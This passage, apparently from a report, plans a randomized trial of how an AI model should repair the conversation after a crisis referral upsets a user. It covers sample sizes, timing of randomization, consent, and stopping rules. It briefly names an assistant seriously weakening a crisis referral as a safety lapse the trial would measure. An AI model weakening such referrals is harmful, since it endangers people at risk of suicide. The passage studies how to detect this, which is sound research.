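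The trial would have to be large. The best estimate of how much repair training for therapists helps their patients is d = .22. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 325 people per group, assuming the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. Detecting a rise in the use of human help from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 per group. If only 41% answered the follow-up, as in the Koko trial, the researchers would need to start with about 2,700 per group to get 1,100 answers.

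Testing for safety lapses would require a similarly large trial. If the usual assistant seriously weakens a referral in 1% of conversations, showing that repair does not double this rate would take about 1,550 people per group. Even this trial could not show that repair prevents deaths. If nobody among 1,100 people attempted suicide, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 370.

Researchers should randomize people only after the assistant has made a referral and the user has reacted as if hurt. Koko instead randomized 39,450 users as they joined, and only 4% of them went on to post something that suggested a crisis. Randomizing after the reaction would give the groups a similar mix of reactions, as long as the same detector selected people for both. The analysis should include everyone who was randomized, even those who leave at once, because looking only at people who kept talking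 would hide whether a clumsy repair drives people away.

Getting consent for such a test is harder. Koko relied on its terms of use, which let it share users' posts for research, and Jaroszewski and colleagues themselves ask how much users should know about such experiments. The Dutch team asked each visitor for informed consent first. The best time to ask an assistant's users would be well before any crisis, as with Trusted Contact. People who agree in advance may trust the company more than others do, so the results might not apply to the most suspicious users.

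The usual response would also have to be good enough to give to someone in distress. Making it colder than normal so that repair looked better would be wrong. Giving repair to only half of the participants is fair as long as nobody knows whether it helps or harms. Anyone in either group who seemed about to act should get emergency help, and an independent committee should be able to stop the trial if lapses became more common in one group.
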